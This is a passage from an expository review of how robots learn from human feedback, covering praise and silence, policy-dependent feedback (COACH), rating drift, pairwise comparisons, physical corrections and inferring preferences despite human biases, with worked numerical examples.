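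But this study suited I-SABL unusually well. Nearly all the participants had some experience training dogs, and trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Of the 83 sessions, 62 began with a reward-focused strategy. When the researchers later hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. If owners resemble these workers, inferring the strategy will help only a minority of them. The argument for doing it anyway is that it does almost no harm when the teacher is balanced, as the first row of the simulation shows.

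Experience with dogs was the only statistically significant influence on strategy, and only in the first study. The second study had just four people without such experience, too few for a useful comparison. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference, and neither did displaying how much the learner had got right. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10 to 14% without the cry, but this difference could have been chance. These results give manufacturers little guidance on how to get owners to criticise more or less.

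People also change strategy partway through. In about 15% of sessions in the first study, the participant used a different strategy in the second half, most often by starting to punish mistakes after ignoring them earlier. One participant explained that they had allowed for mistakes while the dog was new to the task. I-SABL cannot represent such a change because it fits one pair of silence rates to the whole session.

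The most worrying change is fading praise. Suppose the owner says "good" the first ten times the robot carries a mug upright, then stops commenting because the robot always does it. A robot that is certain she is reward-focused counts each silence as evidence against carrying mugs upright. After 15 silent trips, it will rate carrying them upright as more likely to be wrong than right. I-SABL has some protection, because silences after actions it is sure about raise its estimate of $\mu^+$. But neither algorithm allows for the underlying problem, which is that her praise depends on how well the robot is doing at the time.

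### The same walk, praised and criticised

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action differently depending on what the learner usually does. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided the green tiles. The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them what each kind of dog did. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a safe but unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

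Each participant watched three walks and moved a slider after every step, from −50 for a mild electric shock to 50 for treats and praise. The first two walks matched the dog's reputation. The third was always the alright one, so all participants ended up judging the same behaviour. These were their responses to its first step:

| First two walks | Third walk in comparison | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
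| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if they had seen the dog do worse, and to criticise the same step otherwise. Such *policy-dependent feedback* is a problem for TAMER, policy shaping and SABL, which all assume that a judgement depends only on the action and on what the teacher wants.

### Judging an action by its advantage

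MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which reinforcement learning defines as

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a')$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the robot's current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of the actions the robot currently takes in that state. The advantage is positive if the action's value is higher than this average.

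Suppose the robot has three routes past the laptop. Going over it is worth 0.2, passing close by is worth 0.6, and taking a wide detour is worth 1.0. At first the robot goes over the laptop 60% of the time, passes close by 30% and takes the detour 10%, so the average value is 0.4. Later it goes over the laptop 10% of the time, passes close by still 30% and takes the detour 60%, so the average rises to 0.8.

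| Route | Value | Advantage early on (average 0.4) | Advantage later (average 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Close by | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wide detour | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

An owner who gives feedback this way praises the close route while it is an improvement and criticises it once the robot can do better. She praises the detour less and less as it becomes normal. If the robot always took the detour, its advantage would be zero, and she could stop commenting without teaching the robot anything false.

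A robot that ignores this can draw the wrong conclusion from sensible feedback. Early praise for the close route and later praise for the detour both come to 0.2, so a method that predicts feedback from the action alone could rate the two routes equally.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

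$\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and criticism moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the robot getting more feedback on actions it takes often.

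Suppose the policy has one preference score per route and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. With $\alpha = 1$, early praise of 0.2 for the close route raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.35, mostly by lowering the probability of going over the laptop. Later criticism of −0.2 lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25, and most of the lost probability goes to the detour. Neither update requires the robot to classify the close route as good or bad in itself.

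If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule moves the policy towards one that no small change can improve. The same holds if the feedback equals the action's value minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. An owner with a fixed standard can therefore also teach the robot, provided her feedback reflects how much better one route is than another. She can't see the robot's probabilities and has to estimate them from its behaviour, another reason to watch it in varied situations first. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any signal measured against the learner's current competence, even one that doesn't come from a person, is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

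However, the dog experiment only partly supports the advantage as a description of how people give feedback. An alright dog that repeats its usual walk has an advantage of zero, yet people clearly criticised it, at least as much as they criticised a good dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing the walk with the shortest route, or lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. The results show that the learner's past behaviour influences feedback, but not that people subtract its average.

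### COACH on a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. To allow for reaction time, the program applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to what it had done before that. For +1 and −1, the weight halved with roughly every half second further back. For +4, it halved with every four minutes or nearly so, which meant a single press could reinforce almost everything the robot had done since training began.

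The robot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions, such as approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near. The other two built on earlier lessons. For one of these, the trainer used a technique that animal trainers call *luring*. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

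TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two composite ones, and it tended to forget what it had learned. The researchers reproduced the forgetting on purpose. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a rapid burst of rewards, then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one ordinary reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, and the ordinary reward lowered that prediction below its prediction for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the action more likely.

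This demonstration was not a fair comparison of the two algorithms. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH handles well, and TAMER had no equivalent of the +4 button. The researchers did not test whether an ordinary owner could train a robot this way in two minutes.

### When the teacher's standard moves

People's feedback can change even when the robot's behaviour stays the same. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a number from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but the workers weren't told.

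When people labelled the same clip "good" or "bad" twice, their answers matched 76.3% of the time. When they used numbers, their two ratings matched exactly only 25.2% of the time, but were within two points of each other 77.7% of the time. Two points is a generous tolerance, since random ratings would fall within it about 40% of the time. But random "good" or "bad" answers would match half the time, so the numerical ratings were no less consistent.

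For 74 of the 90 people, the average also shifted between the two halves by more than half a point on the ten-point scale, or by more than five percentage points in the share of "good". More of them became kinder than stricter. People also used the scales differently from one another. On average, each person's numerical ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, STEADY, sorts each person's ratings into a good pile and a bad pile instead of fixing a boundary at 5. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each new rating in whichever pile leaves the two averages further apart. Suppose an owner who rarely goes below 6 has 9, 9 and 10 in her good pile and 6 and 7 in her bad pile, and now gives another 7. Adding it to the good pile would reduce the distance between the averages from 2.83 to 2.25, while adding it to the bad pile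 would reduce it only to 2.67, so STEADY counts the new rating as criticism. A fixed boundary at 5 would have counted it as praise. STEADY also gives ratings more weight the further they lie from the opposite pile, and moves borderline ratings between piles if the two overlap too much.

The researchers trained a TAMER model on each person's recorded ratings and ran every model ten times on the real arm. Returns, which could range from −50 to 14, averaged 4.22 higher with STEADY than with "good" and "bad", and 5.12 higher than with raw numbers. So a ten-point scale can carry useful extra information if the program first learns how each person uses it.

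STEADY handles differences between people better than changes over time, because old ratings stay in the piles. If the owner grows stricter over several months, her early ratings will still affect how the robot interprets new ones. An alternative in the same test compared each rating only with the previous 20, which should help it adapt to a changing standard. It did worse than STEADY by 6.07, possibly because it calls roughly half the ratings bad even during a run of good behaviour.

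In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) use a much shorter memory. They reanalysed slider feedback that 50 people had given to programs learning three video games. The same person often rated nearly identical moments very differently at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward a learner for exploring and later expect results. Their images of the ratings are consistent with this, but also with inattention.

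Their method compares only moments from the same five seconds, when the person's standard has probably not changed. Ten ratings in that window give 45 pairs. The program treats rating differences below 5% of the scale as ties and trains a reward function on the resulting comparisons. This training worked better than fitting the raw ratings in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. It did slightly worse in one of the games when feedback from all 50 people was used.

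In a second version, the 50 reward functions voted on each comparison. This version did well with everyone's feedback, and in two games it beat a reward written by experts. Voting makes sense when everyone wants the same thing, such as finding the treasure. In a home, the vote could overrule an owner who is more protective of her laptop than most people.

### What teachers say they would do

Most of these studies offered people a slider or a couple of buttons. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, instead showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of learning, and asked how they would help. In the 204 answers, some people compared the robot's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, and others compared it with what the task required. MacGlashan's experiment seems to have mixed these two kinds of judgement.

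People also withheld feedback for several reasons. Some wanted the robot to explore by itself or wanted to see whether it had finished learning. Others were satisfied, and one had run out of ideas. In SABL's model, silence can only reflect a judgement that the robot was right or wrong, so the model can't represent someone who stays silent to let the robot explore. Some participants wanted to add a sensor or remove some of the vases instead of giving any feedback, which no interpretation of praise could detect.

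These people never taught a robot, and one researcher sorted most of their answers, so the study is better evidence of the range of habits than of how common each one is. Hilpert and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Christofi's group, which found that people tended to give feedback earlier in a session and demonstrations later. A robot may therefore need to expect the kind of signal to change during teaching, as well as the teacher's standard.

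### Choosing a method and noticing a bad choice

The designer can check a teacher's habits before choosing an algorithm. For example, the robot can perform a few actions that the teacher has already confirmed are right and a few that she has confirmed are wrong, while the designer counts how often she stays silent after each kind. If she is silent much more often after one kind than the other, I-SABL can learn from her silence. If she is silent about equally often after both, the robot can ignore it.

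Another check is to show her the same mediocre trip before and after the robot improves. If she praises it the first time and criticises it the second, an algorithm like COACH is the better choice. One reversal isn't enough evidence, because Yu's participants changed almost a quarter of their "good" and "bad" answers when the robot hadn't changed. The designer should use several clips and repeat some before the robot learns anything new, to measure how much her answers vary when the robot stays the same.

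For numerical ratings, the program should learn each person's scale. If a person's standard changes quickly, it helps to compare only moments close together in time, though this loses information about whether today's trips are better than last week's.

After training starts, the robot's mistakes can help to identify a poor choice:

| What the owner notices | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
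| The robot repeats an error more confidently each time she ignores it | It takes silence for approval | Infer her strategy, or ignore silence |
| It drops a good habit after she stops praising it | It takes silence for criticism | Ignore silence about actions it has mastered |
| It stays with a mediocre route that she praised early on | It treats old praise as permanent | Use COACH, or give old feedback less weight |
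| A mild "good" makes it abandon the right action | It averages strong and weak praise | Treat any praise as support |
| It takes her low ratings for praise | It assumes the wrong scale | Fit the scale to her ratings |

No available algorithm covers all of these at once. COACH doesn't use silence as feedback, and I-SABL doesn't allow for the robot's progress, so neither fully suits an owner who both ignores mistakes and raises her standards. The robot can at least find out what her silence meant by asking whether the trip was all right.

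## Asking for comparisons and corrections

The owner can easily answer "Was that trip all right?", but her standard may change from week to week. If the robot shows her two trips and asks which is better, she can judge them against each other instead. She can also push the robot's arm to show what she wants changed.

### From a reward difference to an answer

Most methods that learn from comparisons use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives the probability that the owner prefers route $A$ to route $B$ as

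$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The probability that she picks $A$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If $A$'s reward is 0.1 higher, she picks $A$ 52% of the time, barely more than chance. If it is 2 higher, she picks $A$ 88% of the time. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) trace the formula to the Luce-Shepard choice rule, a common model of choice in economics and psychology.

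After each answer, the robot changes its weights to make that answer more probable. If the reward is $w \cdot \Phi$ and she picked $A$, one learning step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[1 - P(A \succ B)\bigr]\,\bigl(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\bigr)$$

The term in square brackets measures how unexpected her answer was. It is 0.48 if the robot gave her answer a probability of 0.52, and 0.12 if the probability was 0.88.

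### Questions nobody can answer

The robot also has to decide which pairs to show. One popular method, *volume removal*, looks for the pair whose answer should eliminate the most reward functions. For two options, it looks for the highest value of

$$1 - \bar p_A^2 - \bar p_B^2$$

Here $\bar p_A$ is the probability that she picks $A$, averaged over the reward functions the robot still considers possible, and $\bar p_B$ is the same for $B$. The score peaks at 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely.

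But the robot may be unsure which answer she will give either because it doesn't know her taste or because she can't tell the routes apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that two identical routes get the best possible score under volume removal. In its example, a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half, but the speeds are so close that she has to guess. Volume removal still works fairly well in practice, because the search usually settles on a more informative pair without finding the one with the best score.

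Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing pairs by *information gain* instead:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\bigr]$$

$H$ is uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer. The second is her own uncertainty when she answers, averaged over the weights she might have. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

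Suppose the robot is considering two equally likely reward functions, one that favours route $A$ and one that favours route $B$ by the same amount:

| Reward difference | She gives the expected answer | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.5 | 0.002 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |

Volume removal rates all three questions equally, although the last yields about 260 times as much information as the second.

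Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people in simulations of driving and of tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. In all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions significantly easier. Volume removal produced more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in the two simulations. In those simulations, people also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain. The researchers skipped this last test on the real robot because it would have needed too much computation.

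The method relies on the Bradley-Terry model to predict which questions are easy, but two routes may differ greatly in reward and still look the same to the owner. An interface should therefore also let her answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the model with a threshold for the smallest difference a person notices. With the threshold they used in simulations, she says "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 22% of the time when they differ by 2. With this option, a pair of identical routes is no longer the best question under volume removal, but choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning in all four simulated tasks.

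Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always help. Booth and colleagues recount that Ibarz's group tried showing people the clips its reward model was most uncertain about. This didn't improve learning and slowed the collection of clips, so the group went back to choosing clips at random.

### Starting and ending in the same place

Two trips are easier to compare when they start at the same spot on the table and end at the same spot on the shelf, because then only the route differs.

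Jain and colleagues generated varied routes between a fixed start and end. The figures in their paper overlay the routes, which makes the differences easy to see. But according to Booth and colleagues, people in Jain's experiments watched the robot perform the movements one after another and then ranked them from memory. Jain's group named this as a limitation because memorising the movements made the feedback less effective. Christiano's group and Ibarz's showed clips side by side, but the clips had different starts and ends. A kitchen interface can show routes with shared endpoints together, which is the structural alignment described earlier.

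Shared endpoints also help to avoid a dispute about what people are comparing in the first place.

### Total reward or regret

The usual assumption is that a person adds up the reward within each clip and tends to prefer the higher total. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

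$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the robot could collect from state $s$. Regret resembles the advantage used by COACH, but it is measured against the best policy instead of the current one.

Suppose the shelf is four steps away and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the shelf, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so under the first model the owner chooses at random. But the first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If she compares regret, she prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

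When two clips start in the same state and end in the same state, their $V^*$ terms cancel. The difference in regret then equals the difference in total reward, so the two models predict the same answers. The choice of model therefore matters mainly for short excerpts, which researchers often use because whole tasks take too long to watch.

Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons based on regret, a robot can find a reward function with the same best policies as the person's own. Comparisons based on total reward don't guarantee this. Suppose the robot adds 2 to the reward for every step, so that each step earns 1 instead of −1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But the robot would now put off reaching the shelf for as long as it could.

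People on Mechanical Turk also compared behaviours in a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better behaviour. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when the task is new to them. It also requires more computation, because the robot has to estimate $V^*$ again whenever its reward function changes.

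*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare regret but the robot assumes they compare total reward. The robot then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that shortfall as a reward. It may still behave well in the room where it learned, because the best action there has the highest score. But the best action depends on where the furniture is, so the scores could mislead the robot once the owner moves the desk.

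### Training people to match the model

A designer could also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first taught people the scoring of the delivery game. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid for each move. People then compared clips of up to three moves. The researchers tried several ways of steering them towards one model or the other, and counted how many of their choices that model predicted:

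| What the researchers did | Total reward: without and with steering | Regret: without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity next to each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to work it out | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game, tested it in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

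All six increases were statistically significant. The first method is only a proof of concept, because a robot that could display the true quantity would not need to ask. The last method replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Without any steering, people's choices were closer to the regret rule than to the total-reward rule in all four experiments, which explains why there was less to gain by steering them towards regret. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people gave the total-reward rule 4.2 out of 7 and the regret rule 6.3. But regret was harder to calculate, and when the game changed, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in total reward.

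A better match between people's choices and the model didn't always lead to better learning. When people learned and applied the total-reward rule in the same game, their choices fitted the model well, but the robot learned worse behaviour than it did from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem with clips of equal length. Adding 50 artificial comparisons, in which one clip reached the destination early, improved the results.

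The groups in the last three experiments had only nine or ten people each. The researchers also excluded many participants who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. They haven't yet tried this with robots. For an owner comparing short clips, regret looks like the better assumption, since people already lean towards it. Showing the owner whole trips with shared endpoints is simpler still.

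### Learning from a push

A person pushes the robot at one point in its movement, but the robot needs a complete route to compare with its plan. It can get one by smoothly bending the planned route so that the pushed point moves furthest and its neighbours move less. It then updates its weights using the rule from the earlier example of the push past the laptop. That rule is the comparison update above without the term in square brackets, and with the opposite sign because the weights in that example were penalties.

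Robots had typically treated a person's pushes as disturbances. According to Booth and colleagues, Bajcsy and colleagues used the pushes to learn what the person wanted, at first updating every feature that a push changed and in later work only the feature that it changed most.

Suppose the robot measures closeness to the laptop, height and tilt, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and all three count against a route. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally lowers and tips the mug a little. With a step size of 0.5, the two methods change the penalties as follows:

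| Feature | Planned route | Corrected route | Change when updating all | Change when updating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | 5 | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Height | 4 | 3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |

The first method also teaches the robot to put less weight on avoiding tilt, so it may protect the owner's laptop but spill her coffee. Booth and colleagues report that updating one feature at a time taught the robot more effectively in Bajcsy's comparison. They find this surprising because correcting everything at once sounds more efficient. But it is hard to change only one feature when moving a heavy arm, so small changes in the others are often accidental.

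The restriction makes correction take longer when the owner wants to change two things, because she has to push twice. The result also depends on how the designer scales the features. If tilt were measured in degrees and closeness in metres, tilt would almost always appear to change most.

### How the robot's record changes the corrections

The owner also has to decide whether to step in, and that depends on what she has seen the robot do before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. For half the people, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts if left alone, and for the other half in 25%. Its movements were efficient, exaggerated to reveal the target early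 (*legible*), or misleading.

The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and leave it alone. Instead, people were stricter with it:

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also stepped in earlier with the good robot than with the poor one when the movements were efficient or legible. With legible movements, an average of 16% of the route remained when people grabbed the good robot, compared with 4% for the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legible movement did not significantly improve people's ability to tell successes from failures, although there were only ten people for each combination of skill and movement.

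These habits affect what a robot should infer when nobody corrects it. Wang and colleagues advise against treating silence as approval of a good robot, because they report that 7.1% of its uncorrected attempts failed, compared with 4.1% for the poor robot. But those figures don't match the table. If a quarter of the good robot's attempts were heading for failure and people missed 2.8% of those, only about 1% of its uncorrected attempts should have failed. The same calculation gives about 26% for the poor robot. The table therefore supports the opposite conclusion, that silence is much weaker evidence of success when the robot often fails.

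When someone does push the robot's arm, the robot still has to infer whether they approved of its movement up to that point. Wang and colleagues recommend giving that earlier movement less weight if the robot performs poorly, because people let it make large errors before they step in. The push itself is more reliable evidence, and people who put in more effort tended to make more precise corrections. However, this link was weak in all cases, and it was weaker when the poorly performing robot moved legibly than when it moved efficiently.

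The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script and never improved. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether owners become stricter as their corrections make a robot better.

### Choosing what to ask for

Every question takes some of the owner's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each comparison's information gain and prove that the robot should stop asking once the result is negative for every remaining question. A designer could extend this rule to choose between kinds of signal.

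Suppose we count each minute of the owner's time as a loss of 0.5 bits. A demonstration takes a minute and a half, and a comparison takes half a minute. The first demonstration should narrow eight equally likely reward functions down to two, a gain of 2 bits of information.

| Stage | Demonstration | Comparison | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.00 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 0.47 − 0.25 = 0.22 | Ask for a demonstration |
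| After several demonstrations | 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 | 0.47 − 0.25 = 0.22 | Ask for a comparison |
| After several comparisons | 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.45 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 | Stop asking |

The 2026 simulations by Larian and colleagues broadly support starting with demonstrations, although they counted signals rather than minutes. Ibarz's group used this order in practice, training its program on demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons. Christofi's group found that people may tend towards the opposite order without guidance.

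Corrections work best when most of a movement is right. If the arm carries the mug well but passes too close to the laptop at one point, a single push is quicker than demonstrating the whole movement again. If the owner has to push in several places, or her pushes don't match anything the robot can measure, a new demonstration or a new feature will help more.

Comparisons suit movements that a person can judge but can't perform well, such as steering an arm with seven joints at a steady speed. They are less useful when both routes the robot offers are bad, because her answer only shows which one she dislikes less. The interface should therefore let her answer "neither", and the robot can then ask her to show it a better route.

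## Reusing feedback across teachers and tasks

An owner who has answered thirty questions and pushed the arm a dozen times has put real work into her robot. The manufacturer would like to reuse that work in other homes, in the next version of the robot and for other jobs. Whether it can depends on three separate claims about methods that learn from feedback:

| The method can ignore | What would have to be true |
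|---|---|
| Who the teacher is | The same word, push or silence means the same thing from everyone |
| How the robot currently behaves | A person who praises a route today would have praised it at any stage of training |
| What the task is | What the robot learned about a person or a signal in one task still holds in another |

The studies of SABL and COACH already count against ignoring the teacher and the robot's current behaviour.

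One program can still serve everyone if it adjusts to each teacher, as I-SABL does, and to the robot's progress, as COACH does. Stored feedback does not adjust to either. Suppose the owner praised the robot for passing close beside the laptop when it usually passed over it. Her praise would mislead a later version that already detours around the laptop, unless the log also records which policy she was judging.

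Whether a method can ignore the task depends partly on how much a person's behaviour can reveal about her aims in the first place.

### One behaviour, three explanations

Suppose the owner always carries her mug around the laptop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour. The robot sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. At least three pairs produce exactly what it sees:

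| Planner | Reward | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take this route, and does |
| Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid this route, and fails every time |
| Follow the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She does it out of habit and has no preference |

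The three pairs predict the same action in every state. In the earlier example, moving a cup once was enough to show whether the owner cared about the cup or the laptop. Moving things doesn't help here, because a person who always does the opposite of what she wants will do so in every room. A robot that settled on the second explanation would carry the mug anywhere except around the laptop.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So whatever the robot does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

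Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation down. The three pairs above need little more than the policy itself, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A believable account of the owner, with her aims, forgetfulness and misjudgements, is longer. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in that account adds only a few symbols, so the account in which she wants the opposite of everything is about as simple as the true one. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that program length depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

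The result applies to a robot that assumes nothing about how people turn aims into actions. If the robot assumes that the owner is noisily rational, it can rule out the reversed explanation and the habit. But no amount of watching her can establish that assumption. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because the robot then has to assume that she means what she says. This supports Cederborg's point that every method contains a teacher model, since a method without one couldn't infer anything.

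### Learning a person's biases

Many human mistakes are systematic, but noisy rationality treats them as random. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that attributes the missed deadline to the wrong bias, such as a preference for immediate rewards, might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

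Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone isn't enough to work out what the person wants, because someone who always does the opposite of what she wants is also consistent. They therefore tested two versions of the method, each with a further assumption. In one, they gave the program the true reward for some tasks, so it could learn how the person fell short of it. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started with a planner trained to imitate perfect behaviour, then adjusted it.

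They used twelve simulated demonstrators on small grids. Six were consistent: one was perfect and five had a bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead or being overconfident about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of the same. The program inferred rewards from their behaviour, and the score is the share of the best possible reward that a planner would earn by relying on those inferences. These averages come from their full results:

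| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Consistent | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Learned both together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row shows that without any assumption about competence, the program learned almost nothing useful from 8,000 demonstrations, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

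Shah and colleagues had reservations about their method because it had to represent the planner with a neural network, which plans imperfectly. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the version of their method with known rewards. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's bias. Their full results support the method more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner averaged only 48% with demonstrators who were noisy, as real people are.

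A robot could use the version with known rewards by giving the owner a job with a clear aim, such as taking a mug to the shelf as fast as she can, and studying her mistakes. But it could not expect thousands of demonstrations from her. The assumption that she plans the same way everywhere is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what the robot learns about her at the kitchen table may not apply at the stove.

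A person's bias can even help a robot learn what she wants, if the robot knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the robot can infer her preference.

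### When the teacher model is slightly wrong

No designer will get every bias right, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data.

If the robot assumes that the teacher behaves perfectly, no error in that assumption is harmless. If it assumes instead that she is noisily rational, it can be wrong and still learn a reward with the right best policies, provided that the real teacher takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. This allows for a lot of clumsiness, but not for an owner who usually cuts the corner by the laptop because she misjudges how wide it is. Sometimes the robot also has to rank the policies that aren't the best, for example when it can't carry out the best one. It can then safely be wrong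 only about $\beta$, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option.

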